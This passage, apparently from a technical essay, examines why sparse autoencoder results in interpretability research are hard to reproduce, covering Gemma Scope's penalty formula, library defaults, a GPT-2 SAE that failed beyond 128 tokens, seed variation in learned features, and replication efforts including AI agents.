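McDougall and colleagues say the factor 2/n* makes this push roughly as strong as that of the ordinary penalty λn when n is twice the target. But the slope of the printed formula is 4λ(n − n*)/n*, which is 4λ at n = 2n*, while the slope of λn is λ. A factor of 1/(2n*) would make the two match. If their code uses that factor, anyone who copies the printed formula will apply a push four times too strong. Google DeepMind offers a tutorial notebook on training JumpReLU SAEs, but only the code that trained the release could show for certain which factor the team used.

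The report describes a failed method that readers couldn't have discovered by downloading the finished dictionaries. The team wanted to build its multi-layer dictionaries from features that single-layer SAEs had already learned. Simply joining the features together produced many near-copies, because the same concept appears in several layers. The team therefore ruled out similar features in later layers each time it selected one.

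### How one group's choices become defaults

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 features and medium sparsity for most people studying a model's behavior. The team expected ARENA, a course for AI safety researchers, to switch to the new collection. On the download page for *Gemma Scope 2*, Google tells users to load the weights with SAELens and gives Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs as an example of another set the library can load. A student can go from the course to a finished project without making any decisions about training SAEs.

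Shared code saves time and makes projects easier to compare, and when the maintainers of a library fix a bug, every user who updates gets the fix. But it also keeps old choices in use. Both Gemma Scope releases set Adam's beta1 to zero after Anthropic had withdrawn its advice to do so, and neither report mentions that Google DeepMind's own tests had mildly favored zero.

Researchers also disagree about which recipe is the default. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) found that SAE performance and stability depended heavily on the training recipe. It adopted OpenAI's 2024 recipe as the standard and started the offset at the geometric median of the data. Gemma Scope and current versions of SAELens start it at zero, which can be a poor choice for models whose activations lie far from zero.

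Even the loss can differ between libraries. In early 2024, Bloom's code divided the squared error by the variance of the activations, while dictionary_learning, the library Marks used, took the square root of the error. If the activations in a later layer are twice as large, the error term in Bloom's version stays the same and the sparsity penalty doubles, so the same λ gives sparsity more weight. In dictionary_learning both terms double, so the balance doesn't change. Someone who moved a λ from one library to the other would have to know this or search for a new value.

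Benchmarks can have built-in assumptions too. Nelson and colleagues scored four designs on SAEBench, a shared set of tests for SAEs. One test sets chosen features to zero to see whether this removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. An ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.38, and three designs that allow negative feature values scored between 0.29 and 0.35. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favor TopK, because zero clearly means "absent" only when a feature can't be negative. A team that chose a design by this score might reject designs that allow negative values because of how the test works.

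### The SAEs that failed after 128 tokens

Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs came with good reconstruction scores, but Marks got much worse scores when evaluating the downloaded weights with separate code. Replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss from about 3.3 to 4.38 at layer 7 and 6.45 at layer 1. Loss is logarithmic, so the increase at layer 1 means the model typically gave the correct next token about 1/23 as much probability.

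Bloom and Marks looked for the cause in the comments below Bloom's post. They considered whether Marks had used the wrong layer, too much padding or different text. Marks tried again with text from the dataset Bloom had trained on, and the problem remained. Bloom then thought the two programs handled an offset differently, but correcting for this helped with only some of the SAEs.

Logan Smith found the answer by plotting the error at each position in the text. The SAEs worked well for the first 128 tokens and much worse after that. Bloom had trained and evaluated them on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had evaluated them on passages of any length. When Marks cut the passages to 128 tokens, the two sets of scores agreed.

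Marks's own SAEs, trained on Pythia-70M, didn't have this problem, although they also used passages of up to 128 tokens. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so its activations at position 500 may contain something that was absent from the training data of an SAE trained on short passages. Pythia's way of representing position generalizes better to long passages. The two commenters thought this was the likely explanation but didn't test it.

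A methods section that listed a context length of 128 would have given Marks a useful clue. It couldn't have included the SAEs' failure on longer text, because Bloom didn't know about it and was surprised to find out. Discovering the failure required running the weights under different conditions. The weights alone weren't enough to explain the discrepancy, which also took two evaluation programs, several rounds of comments and help from a third researcher. Marks could probably have skipped most of this search if each score had been published with the passage length used to calculate it. Gemma Scope's evaluations state their passage length, 1,024 tokens.

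### Why a complete recipe can return different features

Someone who has all of a team's code and data can still end up with a different dictionary by changing the random seed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how different. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity, and averaged over the n pairs:

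$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert \cos(d_i, d'_j) \rvert$$

Song and colleagues measured agreement with a score that lets each learned feature count as the match for only one other, whereas Sharkey's MMCS score can reuse the same feature. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M, a small public language model. That result comes from the setting with the highest agreement in a hyperparameter sweep, so a team that tunes for reconstruction may get a lower score.

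Similarity also varied widely between features. Those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. About 8% of all pairs had a similarity below 0.34, and in these pairs the two runs had usually learned different things. When a language model compared written explanations for samples of these pairs, it rated their similarity between 1.7 and 3.3 out of 10, compared with 8.3 for pairs above 0.58.

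Song and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. When they gave SAEs 160 features to learn 80 true ones, the SAEs matched the true features well, at 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. Several learned features could fit the same true feature, and each run learned a different selection. When they gave SAEs 80 features for 800 true ones, agreement between runs fell to 0.60 because the SAEs didn't have room for all the true features. The researchers argue that a language-model SAE can have both problems at once, with plenty of room for common concepts and too little for rare ones.

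Two runs can also learn similar dictionaries but use them differently. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. An encoder can build the input (2, 1) from twice the first direction plus the second, or from the first plus √2 times the third. Both answers are exact and use two features. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries always allow this kind of ambiguity, and they measured how often runs disagreed in practice. Each of their SAEs used 40 features per input. After matching the dictionaries, they found that two TopK runs had about 23 of those 40 features in common, which is 40% of all the features that either run used.

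In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) improved agreement by dropping the encoder and searching for the best feature values separately for each input. The table compares their results, averaged over two small language models and two vision models, with those from Pythia-160M. The last column mixes two measures, so its numbers can't be compared between studies.

| Study | Method | Agreement between dictionaries | Agreement on individual inputs |
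|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | TopK | 0.80 | Not reported |
| Nelson and colleagues | TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 (shared active features) |
| Nelson and colleagues | TopK with negative values allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 (shared active features) |
| Nelson and colleagues | Their design with a multi-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 (shared active features) |
| Choi and colleagues | Average of six SAE designs | About 0.71 | About 0.57 (correlation of values) |
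| Choi and colleagues | Separate search for each input | 0.84 | 0.78 (correlation of values) |

The multi-step encoder's results show that gains on synthetic data may not carry over to real models. It raised the share of active features that two runs had in common from 0.49 to 0.997 on one kind of synthetic data, but did slightly worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia's activations. Choi and colleagues' method is more promising, but it takes more compute to train, and they haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters. It also beat the best existing design on dictionary agreement by only 1.9%.

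A high agreement score can also come from a worse dictionary. When Choi and colleagues removed the part of their method that discourages near-copies, agreement on Pythia rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but 3,191 of the 12,288 features were now duplicates. Repeated runs can also all fail in the same way. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* followed a fully specified protocol to train 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known features. Every run reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all 256.

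### Keeping a dictionary or keeping a method

Readers need the trained weights to examine the same dictionary a post describes, because following the training recipe produces only a similar one. For example, the Gemma Scope 2 announcement shows feature 50705 at layer 53 of the largest chat model. Someone who retrained that SAE from a perfect description wouldn't find the same feature at that number, and if the feature were rare, they might not find it at all. Claims about a single feature should therefore come with the weights. If the claim is that one training method beats another, a single set of weights is poor evidence, and readers need the recipe and results from several seeds.

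For selected layers, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained from extra random seeds at one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. A researcher can check whether a feature also appears in these SAEs before building an argument on it.

Code and weights don't show why a team chose its settings. McDougall and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00007 for every run, with dictionaries ranging from about 16,000 to 1 million features. Under OpenAI's square-root rule, the highest workable rate differs eightfold across that range. The team may have found one rate that worked at every size, or it may have accepted a poor rate at some sizes for simplicity. Someone training a dictionary of a new size would want to know which.

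This matters most to people who work on other models. Weights can carry over to a close relative. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B preserved the chat version's predictions almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat version itself. But an SAE trained on Gemma is no use for a protein model, and Simon and colleagues found that training settings that suit a language model may fail there too. For researchers who study such models, a record of what failed and why would be more useful than another set of trained weights.

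### Replication groups and AI agents

If the original team doesn't supply the missing details, somebody else may find them by repeating the work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* mentions Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety papers in one place. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the group says that during a summer fellowship in 2026 it encountered incomplete code, parameters that differed from those in the paper, and papers with no public code.

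Once the group had a working replication, testing a new model took one command or, at most, one prompt to Claude. It expected each rerun to cost between nothing and $5,000. Writing up the results could take longer than the engineering, which suggests that easier programming won't by itself produce better records. Shared code did replace some of the work in one case, when the group decided not to replicate a paper from scratch because its code was good and other people had already confirmed its results. But most of the experiments the group lists concern the behavior of language models, and nobody seems to be systematically replicating SAE training recipes.

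AI agents could make this much less work. One commenter on *Where are the AI safety replications* had repeated parts of a paper in three hours on the day it came out, and was considering replications as a benchmark for automated research. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that examine an interpretability project's code and data as well as its paper. They check whether the experiments make sense together, whether the results reproduce and whether they generalize. The agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. A conference could use similar agents to look for mismatches between text and code in every submission, which few human reviewers have time to do. The agents need code and data to examine, which is another reason to release both.

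Agents can also do research with finished SAEs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gave ten agent configurations 20 tasks. The agents came close to an expert baseline at finding features that distinguish concepts, but fell well short of it at using features to steer a model's behavior. Testing hypotheses carefully mattered more than exploring a lot. None of this directly measures how well an agent can rebuild a training recipe from a web page, but an agent could catch many of the mistakes described earlier. For example, it could implement Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, notice that the decoder's shape doesn't work, and try both readings of an ambiguous threshold.

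An agent would still need as much computing power as a student would to repeat a search, and it would also need a criterion for success. If its SAE differed from the published one, it couldn't distinguish a failed replication from ordinary variation between seeds unless the original team had reported that variation or released several sets of weights. Agents may help most inside the labs, where they could turn existing logs into a draft tuning history for the team to check and explain.
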